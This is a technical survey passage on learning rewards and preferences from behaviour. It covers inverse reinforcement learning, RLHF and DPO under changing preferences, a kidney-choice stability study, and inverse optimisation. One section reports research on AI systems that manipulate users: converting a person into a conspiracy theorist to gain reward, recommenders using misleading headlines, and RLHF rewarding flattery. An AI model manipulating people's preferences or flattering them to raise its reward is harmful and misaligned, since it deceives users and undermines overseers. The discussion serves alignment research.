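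The methods also disagree about whether the demonstrator knows that its reward will change. In dynamic IRL, an animal plans at each step as though its present reward will last forever, and each intention in the switching models works in the same way. Shehab and colleagues' demonstrator knows the whole future course of its rewards. Their soft Q-function at step $t$ uses the value at step $t+1$ under the rewards that will apply then:

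$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \ln \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{t+1}(s',a')\big).$$

Dynamic IRL has $Q_t$ on both sides of this equation.

The difference matters whenever a choice has later consequences. Suppose the stall offers a loyalty card on the evening of day 50. The card costs 5, on the same scale as the rewards, and adds 1 to the reward of every stall lunch over the next ten days. Someone who expects their taste to stay the same will expect to gain about 9 from the card and buy it. Someone who knows their taste will reverse overnight expects to gain less than 2 and turns it down. An observer who assumes no foresight can't reconcile this refusal with the 45 stall lunches, and may conclude that the person had already lost interest in the stall or made a mistake.

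This disagreement also affects comparisons between the methods. In another simulation, Shehab and colleagues let the weights on home and water drift at random, inferred the rewards and used them to plan in two altered grids. The rewards inferred by their method led to nearly the same behaviour as the true ones, while those from dynamic IRL did less well, and in one grid did worse than a single fixed reward. But the simulated demonstrator foresaw how its rewards would change, which their method assumes and dynamic IRL does not. Dynamic IRL also learned from far fewer demonstrations, because it couldn't handle as many.

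A demonstrator's actions depend on how they judge the future as well as on whether they foresee the change in reward. Shehab and colleagues' demonstrator accepts each future reward as the right standard for the time when it applies. Someone else might foresee the same change but judge the future by their present taste, like the people in the earlier gym example who know that they will later want to go home. If they love the stall today but expect to be bored with it tomorrow, they might pay for ten lunches there in advance to make sure that they keep going. An observer who assumed that they didn't foresee the change would infer from the purchase that they expected to keep enjoying the stall.

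## People whose stated preferences change

An observer can also ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from what they do. Developers of language models do this on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's choices between pairs of answers. But stated preferences change too, and a system that learns from them may be able to influence them.

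### How comparisons become a reward

The observer wants a reward $r(x,a)$ for each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$. The usual behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(a \succ a'\,|\,x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. The observer picks the reward that makes the recorded comparisons most likely, then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

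$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually its own earlier version.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Under the best policy for this objective, the reward of an answer equals $\tau \ln \big(\pi(a|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)\big)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The observer can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

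Neither method considers when a comparison was made, so both give old comparisons as much weight as new ones and treat a change of mind as noise (Son, Bankes et al., 2024, *Right Now, Wrong Then*).

### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's answers change within two weeks. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

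The researchers invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

Participants saw six of the comparisons twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time. On average, they departed from their own majority answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when the same number of features favoured each patient. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own majority answer about 34 to 38% of the time.

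A changed answer doesn't always mean a changed preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who always values one patient 1.39 more than the other still picks the other 20% of the time. With a difference of 2.75, this falls to 6%. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just random noise, because they were more common when a participant found the comparison difficult. But they measured difficulty by how close the two patients' fitted scores were, and a Boltzmann chooser with fixed preferences also makes the most random errors when the scores are close.

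The differences between sessions are better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. Independent noise would reduce agreement equally whether sessions were two or eight days apart, so something else was probably changing too.

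The researchers also divided the participants into four groups, by splitting them at the median for the stability of their answers and again for the stability of their fitted models:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more features at the start |
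| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with large changes in their weights |

These numbers don't show how common real change is, because a split at the median always puts about half the participants on the unstable side. The large changes in the last group could also be partly noise, since the researchers estimated eight weights from only 60 answers.

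Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show why an individual's answers changed, and their study doesn't separate noise from real change. Someone who relies on fewer features by the last session may be tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide to what they want. Or they may have worked out what matters to them, which would make the later answers better. The researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons, though these may not match their choices. In this study, people with stable answers tended to report using more features than their choices suggested.

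Models trained on the answers were less accurate for unstable participants. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, although this model made more errors for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because random answers are hard to predict even if the preference behind them never changes.

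The researchers also trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, errors increased significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests, though the increase was modest. After training on the first session, this group's error rate started at about 24% and rose by at most about one percentage point each time the number of later comparisons doubled. Changes over months or years may be larger, and doctors who make real decisions may answer differently from members of the public.

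### Giving old answers less weight

Son and colleagues adapt DPO to changing preferences by letting the reward depend on time and giving recent comparisons more weight. If $T$ is the present and the person preferred $a_i$ to $a'_i$ at time $t_i$, the observer minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \ln \sigma\!\left(\tau \ln \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i|x_i)} - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(a'_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'_i|x_i)}\right).$$

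Here $\gamma$ discounts the past instead of the future, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Suppose an assistant asks someone every day whether they would rather have lunch at the stall or the canteen. They choose the stall on 90% of the first 80 days and on 10% of the next 20, so $D$ has gone from 2.20 to −2.20. With equal weights, the estimate is 1.05, which wrongly implies that they still prefer the stall. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it is −0.47, which has the right sign but is much too close to zero. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it is −2.10, but this estimate is about as reliable as one based on only nine answers.

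The method doesn't assume that change is sudden or gradual. It assumes a known limit $B_T$ on the total change, measured in the same way as $V_T$ in the previous section. With $d$ reward parameters, Son and colleagues set $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. They then bound the expected reward that the trained policy loses at time $T$, compared with the best policy for the person's current reward. With $n$ comparisons spread over the whole period, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

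$$d\; B_T^{1/2}\; n^{-1/4}.$$

If the total change in preferences stays the same, collecting 16 times as many comparisons halves the bound. But if preferences drift steadily, the bound gets worse as data accumulate, as does Cha's bound in the previous section.

The bound also can't hold for every sudden change. If the person's taste reverses after the last comparison but before the assistant acts, the data are the same as if nothing had changed, so no weighting can reveal the reversal. The bound depends only on the size of the changes, so it also needs a condition on their timing.

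Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The method predicted current preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped.

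In tests with a sudden change, the advantage reached 20 percentage points when the change was recent and affected most of the comparisons. When there was no change, the two methods did equally well. However, in one set of these tests the researchers chose $\gamma$ using the date of the change, which an observer with real data usually wouldn't know.

The method also assumes that the newest answers are the right ones to follow. If the participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features because they were tired, the method would give more weight to their least careful answers.

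Two later papers extend the idea. *ATLAS* (2026) keeps updating the reference model as preferences change. Its analysis suggests that regular updates can reduce the average loss over time, whereas a fixed reference can cause a persistent error. However, this analysis covers a much simpler problem than training a language model. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time weights within a single conversation, where what the user wants may change from one message to the next.

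### Keeping a record that can change

Changing a preference that a reward model has learned requires more training, as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) points out. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) instead store each user's preferences as written notes that an AI agent can look up and edit. When a user asks for their favourite drink, the agent checks its notes and asks the user if the notes don't help. It then acts, and if the user objects that they now prefer Sprite to Coke, it rewrites the note.

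The analysis assumes that preferences switch suddenly at most $K$ times and stay fixed in between, and that one correction is enough to update the notes. An agent that learns from corrections then makes at most about one mistake per switch, plus any caused by ambiguous requests. An agent that never receives corrections can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. To make mistakes on ambiguous requests rare as well, the agent has to ask more questions per ambiguous request as the number of tasks grows. For 1,000 tasks, this means about ten yes-or-no questions before each ambiguous request is carried out, which few people would tolerate.

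The researchers tested the agents on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. The agents learned each user's preferences, and then the users switched to new ones and the agents learned again. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly in tests after each round of learning, when the agents received no more feedback:

| Agent | Household, before switch | Household, after switch | Shopping, before switch | Shopping, after switch |
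|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the switch in the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the one with no memory. Its old notes seemed to cover every request, so it stopped asking questions. Questions still helped the agent that also learned from corrections, mainly by preventing mistakes early on.

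Even the best agent failed on about 30% of tasks after the switch. The users had many preferences that depended on the situation, such as tea when drowsy, so a single correction probably revealed only part of what had changed. The agent may also overreact to a passing mood, because it can rewrite a note after one complaint. In the switching models in the previous section, a change of taste became plausible only after two or three canteen lunches in a row. A clear statement such as "I like Sprite most now" is stronger evidence than a single choice, but the kidney study shows that people's answers can vary within days.

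### Using the time people take to answer

Binary answers show which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so an observer usually needs many answers to estimate the difference in reward. Response times can help. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the difference in reward, $u$, so strong preferences produce faster and more consistent answers.

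Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this model to recover the difference. Let $z$ be 1 for one option and −1 for the other, let $t$ be the decision time, and put the thresholds at $\pm\tfrac12$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\frac{u}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1}{2u}\tanh\frac{u}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

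Without the times, this is just the Bradley–Terry model.

Response times could help with a problem from the previous section, where someone's stall lunches fell from 90% to 75% of days and the observer couldn't tell whether the preference had weakened or the choices had become more careless. In the diffusion model, a careless person has a lower threshold and decides on less evidence. Halving the preference raises the average decision time from 0.18 to 0.23 in the model's units, while halving the threshold lowers it to 0.06. But the formula above assumes a fixed threshold, so applying it to the careless person's quick answers would give a preference twice as strong as before. The observer would have to estimate the threshold as well.

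The kidney study offers some support for this account, because participants who took longer tended to give less stable answers, as the model predicts for close decisions. Among participants with unstable answers, those whose fitted models also changed were faster than the rest, which may mean they chose less carefully.

Sun and colleagues use response times to help a model adapt to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a one-layer transformer, a basic form of the neural network used in language models, can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The proof depends on how their transformer works, although they describe the result as a fundamental limit of binary choices. The transformer averages the examples and applies one fixed linear rule to the result, and no such rule can recover every possible reward. The choices themselves may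 contain enough information, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the new person converges to their true preferences given enough comparisons.

Response times helped GPT-2 predict the choices of people it had not been trained on. With simulated choices and no response times, it predicted 92.5% correctly for people like those in its training data and 69.4% for a new kind of person. With response times, it predicted 90.5% and 87.5% correctly. In a dataset of food choices by 42 people, response times raised its accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5% when it saw 16 examples.

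The method makes no assumption about how preferences changed before the observer collects those examples, but it treats preferences as fixed during the collection. Its experiments covered only differences between people, not changes in one person. The formula also uses averages over repeated answers, and in the theory these answers come from several people with the same reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the measured time may include reading the options. When people compare two long pieces of text, reading could easily take longer than deciding.

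### When a system can change what people want

In all of these methods, preferences change for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a cognitive state $\theta$ to the usual environment. It represents anything that affects how the person judges events, including their tastes, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action $a$ can affect both the next situation and the next cognitive state:

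$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \,|\, s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and gives the first one a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further one a reward of 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that shows him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps collects

$$-100 + 100\,(H-1).$$

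This is positive whenever $H$ is at least 3. A system that adds up Bob's reward at each moment will therefore choose to convert him, even though he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for any process with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

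They compare eight answers to the question of whose reward should count. The second column shows what each would recommend for Bob over several steps, if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories:

| Whose reward counts | For Bob | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Convert him | Ignores everything the person wanted before the change |
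| The person at the start | Do nothing | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | May rule out almost every useful action |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
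| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
| Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Often permits nothing else |

Using the person's initial reward can be unsafe, even though the system gains nothing from satisfying their later tastes. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him again if he lost interest. The system can also push people away from their initial preferences. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system encourages him, and keeps doing so after he finds that he hates the life, because the original Derek would have approved.

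A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it can still benefit from influence that increases its reward immediately. For example, a recommender system can get more clicks with misleading headlines, even though users will later trust it less. Planning further ahead would discourage this but would make slower forms of manipulation worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table themselves. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that could arise would find it at least as good as doing nothing:

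$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

Among these policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another version worse off. The rule permits influence that every version welcomes, but any single version can block an action by objecting to it.

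We can't tell from the rewards alone which influence is legitimate. Suppose the system instead offered Bob physics lessons, which he hated at first but loved once he understood them. The rewards could be the same, but many people would call this education.

Treating the cognitive state as part of the environment, as the previous section did with hunger, does not help either, because someone still has to decide which of Bob's judgements should count. Using his judgement at each moment, which is the obvious choice, brings back the incentive to convert him.

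Current systems already make such choices implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the person's preferences at each moment. RLHF is closer to following the person's preferences at the end, because people judge an answer after reading it, and a model can be rewarded for flattering or misleading them. Son and colleagues say that their method prioritizes preferences at the time of training, so later users get a model that fits their past preferences. The agent with written notes aims to satisfy the user's current preferences at each step. That is harmless in Liang and colleagues' analysis because their agent can't affect when users' preferences change, but a real assistant might be able to.

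Carroll and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the reward function of every version of the person and how the system's actions affect that person. In practice, the observer would have to learn both. To apply the unanimity rule to Bob, it would need to learn how he would judge things if he were a conspiracy theorist, without turning him into one, and it may not be able to infer that from the comparisons he makes today.

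## Slack in optimality and ranking constraints

The methods in the last four sections need a model of what people do instead of choosing optimally. An observer without such a model can keep the optimality assumption but let it fail by a measured amount, known as slack.

The observer first writes optimality as a list of inequalities. If the person chose option $x_i$ on day $i$, its reward must be at least as high as the reward of every alternative $y$. The observer then allows the inequalities for that day to fail by up to $\xi_i$, and looks for the reward with the smallest total slack:

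$$\min_{r,\,\xi}\ \sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x_i) + \xi_i \geq r(y)\ \text{ for every } y, \qquad \xi_i \geq 0.$$

In this form, the method adds nothing to strict optimality in the lunch example. If $D$ is positive, each of the 30 canteen lunches needs a slack of $D$, and if $D$ is negative, each of the 70 stall lunches needs a slack of $-D$. The total is smallest at $D = 0$, where every choice is equally good and no slack is necessary. To rule out this answer, the observer can require the chosen option to win by a margin, such as 1. For $D$ between −1 and 1, the total slack is then

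$$70\,(1-D) + 30\,(1+D) = 100 - 40D.$$

This falls until $D = 1$. Beyond that point the stall lunches need no slack, but the canteen lunches need more and more, so the estimate is $D = 1$.

Slack guarantees a solution even when the data are inconsistent. Without it, no value of $D$ could make the stall beat the canteen by 1 on 70 days and lose to it by 1 on the other 30. But slack doesn't explain the inconsistency, because the 30 canteen lunches need the same amount whether they resulted from mistakes, experiments, rain or a change of taste.

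Slack also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. The demonstrator who planned only three steps ahead always chose a reward of 1 over a reward of 10 three steps later. An observer can explain this without any slack by assuming that the later reward is worth at most 1.37. The true value of 10 would need a slack of 6.29 for every choice, so the observer would reject it.

### Ranking options from comparisons

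Preference learning often uses the same device on pairs. Suppose option A beats option B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and let $d$ be A's reward minus B's. With a margin of 1, the total slack for $d$ between −1 and 1 is

$$8\,(1-d) + 2\,(1+d) = 10 - 6d,$$

which leads to $d = 1$. If A wins only 6 of 10, the total is $10 - 2d$, and the answer is again 1. The Bradley–Terry likelihood from the previous section gives $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for 8 wins and $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ for 6. An observer who minimises total slack learns which option is better, while one who uses the likelihood also infers how much better from the share of errors.

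The result depends on how the observer penalises the slack. Penalising the sum of squared slacks gives a difference of $2p - 1$, where $p$ is A's share of the wins. Penalising only the largest slack gives 0, because a single loss then counts as much as eight wins.

| What the observer minimises or maximises | 8 wins in 10 | 6 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total slack | 1 | 1 |
| Total squared slack | 0.6 | 0.2 |
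| Largest slack | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry likelihood | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The likelihood is the right choice if people make more errors when the options are close. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people contradicted themselves least often when nearly all the features favoured the same patient, which fits this assumption. The exact formula matters less. Rawat and Rust describe the assumption of Gumbel-distributed influences on choice as restrictive but convenient for computation. If these influences followed a normal distribution instead, the estimates would be 0.84 and 0.25 in units of its standard deviation, a ratio of 3.3 compared with 3.4 under Bradley–Terry.

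Slack is safer if the errors have nothing to do with the strength of the preference. Suppose someone presses the wrong button in one comparison out of five, however much they prefer A. They will choose A about 8 times in 10, and an observer who uses the likelihood will infer a difference of 1.39 whether A is slightly or vastly better. The slack estimate of 1 is the margin the observer chose, so it doesn't measure the strength either, but its order is correct.

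Even with the right model, ten comparisons provide little information about strength. The standard errors of the two Bradley–Terry estimates are 0.79 and 0.65, so the data can't reliably distinguish them.

The strength of a preference matters when a decision involves risk or several people. Suppose A beats B 8 times in 10, and B beats a third option, C, 6 times in 10. With total slack, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. With Bradley–Terry, they are 1.79, 0.41 and 0, so the gamble is worth 0.90, more than twice as much as B. An assistant that used the slack estimates to choose between B and the gamble would be relying on a margin the observer assumed.

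Inconsistent comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 6 times in 10, B beats C 6 times in 10, and C beats A 9 times in 10. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. The smallest possible total slack is 24. Every solution that achieves it puts C above A by 1, with B between them or level with one of them, so the observer keeps the large majority and overrules the two narrow ones.

In language model training, the error rate also depends on who makes the comparisons, so Shejole et al. and Liu et al. estimate workers' competence together with the rewards. Both methods keep a likelihood but change its assumptions about errors. An observer who minimises slack makes no such assumptions but loses information about the strength of preferences.

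### Maximum margin planning

A demonstration of a whole route can have millions of alternatives, so the observer can't list an inequality for each one. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, solved this problem for robots that learn to choose routes from examples. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of road or grass along the route. If $w$ is the list of weights and $f_i(y)$ adds up the features of route $y$ on map $i$, the observer solves

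$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12 \lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top f_i(y_i) + \xi_i \;\geq\; \max_y \big[\,w^\top f_i(y) + L_i(y)\,\big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the demonstrated route, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalized. The margin $L_i(y)$ is larger for routes that differ more from the demonstration. For example, it might count the squares that $y$ crosses but $y_i$ doesn't.

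Suppose someone walks along five squares of road instead of crossing three squares of grass. If each road square costs 1, each grass square must cost at least 1.67 for the road to be the better route. The shortcut crosses three squares that the person avoided, so the margin is 3, and each grass square must cost at least 2.67 for the constraint to hold without slack.

The maximum on the right-hand side replaces the list of alternatives with a single planning problem. The observer solves it repeatedly:

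1. Add a bonus to every square that the demonstrator avoided, and find the best route under this altered reward.
2. Compare the features of that route with those of the demonstration.
3. Lower the weights of features that the planned route has more of, raise the weights of features that the demonstration has more of, and shrink all the weights slightly.

The demonstrated route must score higher than the alternatives even after they receive the bonus. Any fast route planner can do the first step, so the method works on maps too large for a general-purpose solver.

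In one test, Ratliff and colleagues drew a single example route on a satellite image. In a different part of the image, the planner then kept to roads if the example had followed a road, and to trees if it had stayed among trees. In another test, which used laser measurements taken from a helicopter, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted each step separately. The classifier got between 70% and 85% of steps right but produced poor routes. At 85% accuracy, the chance of getting 20 independent steps right is about 4%.

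The penalty on slack, $C$, affects the inferred reward. In the lunch example, the penalty on large weights gives $D = 0.4$ when $C$ is 1, and $D = 1$ when $C$ is 2.5 or more. Ratliff and colleagues used squared slack in their experiments, so the share of inconsistent choices would also affect the size of the weights.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list suboptimal experts as a weakness of the method. Ratliff and colleagues don't claim to avoid this weakness. They aim to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour and take no position on whether the demonstrator has a true reward. The method therefore suits imitation better than learning what someone wants.

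### Slack in the conditions for an optimum

Inverse optimisation studies people who solve a similar problem many times, such as how to set the heating as the weather changes. The observer sees each situation and the decision $x$ made in it, knows which decisions were possible, and looks for parameters $\theta$ of a cost function $F_\theta$ that the person seems to minimise.

Calculus gives a test for whether a decision is optimal. At the best decision, either no small change would lower the cost, or a constraint prevents every change that would. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this precisely. If the constraints are $g_j(x) \leq 0$, there must be numbers $\lambda_j \geq 0$ with

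$$\nabla F_\theta(x) + \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla g_j(x) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_j\, g_j(x) = 0.$$

The number $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly constraint $j$ restricts the solution, and the second condition means that $\lambda_j$ can be nonzero only when constraint $j$ is at its limit. Keshavarz and colleagues proposed in 2011 to allow slack in both conditions and choose the $\theta$ that needs the least slack, as Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) describe in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*.

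Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, compare this with three other measures:

- The predictability loss is the squared distance between the person's decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under $F_\theta$.
- The suboptimality loss is the extra cost of the decision under $F_\theta$, which is $F_\theta(x) - \min_y F_\theta(y)$.
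- The first-order loss takes the slope of the cost at $x$ and calculates how much the person could save if that slope continued all the way to another possible decision.

Suppose someone can take a lunch break of up to 60 minutes and takes 50. The observer hypothesizes that they want 30 minutes and that the cost is the square of the difference between the actual and desired lengths, in units of ten minutes. The predictability and suboptimality losses are both $(5-3)^2 = 4$. The slope at 5 is also 4, and no constraint is at its limit, so the slack in the KKT conditions is 4. The first-order loss is 20 because it extends this slope over the five units down to no break at all.

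Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, for convex costs,

$$\text{first-order loss} \;\geq\; \text{suboptimality loss} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{2}\times\text{predictability loss},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the cost curves. A small suboptimality loss therefore guarantees good predictions if the cost curves enough. If the cost is a straight line, $m$ is 0 and there is no guarantee.

An observer who wants good predictions would prefer to minimise the predictability loss directly, but Aswani and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for large problems. Their exact approach tries a grid of parameter values, which is practical for at most four or five parameters. If the cost is linear in $\theta$, minimising the suboptimality loss is a convex problem, which is much easier to solve. To protect against overfitting, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues choose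 the $\theta$ whose worst-case suboptimality loss is smallest over all datasets that resemble the recorded one.

They point out that an observer should treat measurement errors and human limits differently, even if the two look the same in the data. If a faulty clock recorded the 50-minute break, the observer should try to predict the true length. If the person really takes longer breaks than they would like, the prediction should include this tendency. For the second case, they offer a version of the loss that ignores suboptimality up to a stated limit, which the next section discusses further.

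### When the decisions really are suboptimal

Aswani and colleagues prove that allowing slack in the KKT conditions, or in the condition behind the first-order loss, can lead to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data. They attribute this to the methods measuring errors in units of the objective function, whereas noise affects the decisions themselves.

Minimizing the suboptimality loss can give a wrong estimate for the same reason. Suppose a stall lunch is worth 3 euros more to someone than a canteen lunch, and the stall's extra charge varies evenly between 0 and 4 euros from day to day. The person picks the better option on four days out of five, however much better it is. With unlimited data, the average loss is smallest when the extra worth $D$ is estimated at 2.6 euros instead of 3. The loss is 0.23 per day at that estimate and 0.25 at the true value.

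The estimate is too low because some mistakes lead to larger losses than others. If the person goes to the canteen on a day with no extra charge, they lose 3, but if they go to the stall when it charges 4 extra, they lose only 1. An observer can reduce the total loss by assuming that the person likes the stall less, because the larger losses then appear smaller. If the person made mistakes on 40% of days, the estimate would fall to 2.2. An observer who counted wrong predictions would find the right answer, since $D = 3$ predicts 80% of lunches correctly and $D = 2.6$ only 74%. If the charge varied evenly between 0 and 6 euros, the losses from mistakes on either side of 3 would balance, and the suboptimality loss would also give 3.

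The suboptimality loss is also zero if everything costs nothing, which is the same trivial answer as the constant reward in the first section. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, avoid this by assuming that the person also dislikes extreme decisions. For the choice between A and B, let $y$ be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. The new loss is

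$$\max_{0\leq x\leq 1}\big[\,d\,x - \lambda\,\Omega(x)\,\big] - \big[\,d\,y - \lambda\,\Omega(y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is the probability of picking A, and $\Omega$ is larger for probabilities close to 0 or 1. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary suboptimality loss, and 8 wins out of 10 give $d = 0$.

If $\Omega$ is the negative of the entropy from the first section, the best estimate is $\lambda \ln 4$, which equals the Bradley–Terry estimate of 1.39 when $\lambda = 1$. If $\Omega$ is half the sum of the squared probabilities of the two options, which is closer to what Li and colleagues use, the best estimate is $0.6\lambda$. The added term therefore functions like an assumption about how people make mistakes.

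Li and colleagues tested several losses on simulated decisions with random noise. In one problem with a linear cost, they measured how far the decisions implied by the inferred parameters were from the truly optimal ones:

| Loss | 50 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Slack in the KKT conditions | 7.66 | 8.40 |
| Suboptimality | 3.90 | 1.60 |
| Li and colleagues' loss | 3.03 | 1.33 |

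The suboptimality loss improved with more data here, although the parameters stayed far from the true ones. With a linear cost, noise that averages to zero cancels out of this loss, but real mistakes often can't average to zero. For example, someone who should go to the stall can err only by going to the canteen, so their errors always pull the average in the same direction.

In a test with travel times in Los Angeles, the routes from Li and colleagues' method were less than 1% worse than the best ones, while those from the suboptimality loss were about 30% worse. But the decisions in the test were shortest routes that the researchers had calculated from the travel times, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when people make errors.

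### Objectives that outperform the person

In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (October 2026), Kitaoka looks for an objective that leads to decisions at least as good as the person's in every respect, rather than trying to make suboptimal decisions look optimal.

Suppose a canteen offers three dishes a day, each with a score for taste and a score for health. The person gives taste a weight of 0.7 and health a weight of 0.3, but takes the mediocre dish at the front of the counter on both days:

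| | Tasty dish (taste, health) | Healthy dish (taste, health) | Dish chosen (taste, health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7, 2 | 1, 8 | 2, 2 |
| Tuesday | 3, 2 | 1, 5 | 2, 2 |

With the person's true weights, the tasty dish is best on both days, and the suboptimality losses are 3.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the losses are 2.5 and 1, a smaller total. An observer who minimises the suboptimality loss therefore infers equal weights and recommends the healthy dish on Tuesday, although it tastes worse than the dish the person had. Kitaoka calls such results "compromise weights".

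Kitaoka's loss compares the best option overall with the best option that is at least as good as the person's choice $x'$ in every respect:

$$\max_{x}\ \theta^\top x \;-\; \max_{x\,\geq\, x'}\ \theta^\top x.$$

Only the tasty dish matches or beats the person's choice on both scores. The loss is zero whenever that dish is the best overall on both days, which happens when the weight on taste is at least 0.6. The true weight of 0.7 is in this range, but the method can't distinguish it from the other weights there.

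Kitaoka tested each loss with three minimisation methods on five kinds of planning problem. The new loss gave better results in 14 of the 15 combinations. The gains were clearest in a packing problem where the simulated person took the best selection but randomly left out some items. The two most successful versions of the new method matched or beat the person in every respect in at least 76% of trials at each problem size, compared with at most 16% for the versions with the suboptimality loss. These mistakes fitted the method's assumption exactly, since putting the missing items back always improved the selection. The score also measured what the new method is designed to achieve, rather than whether it had found the person's true weights.

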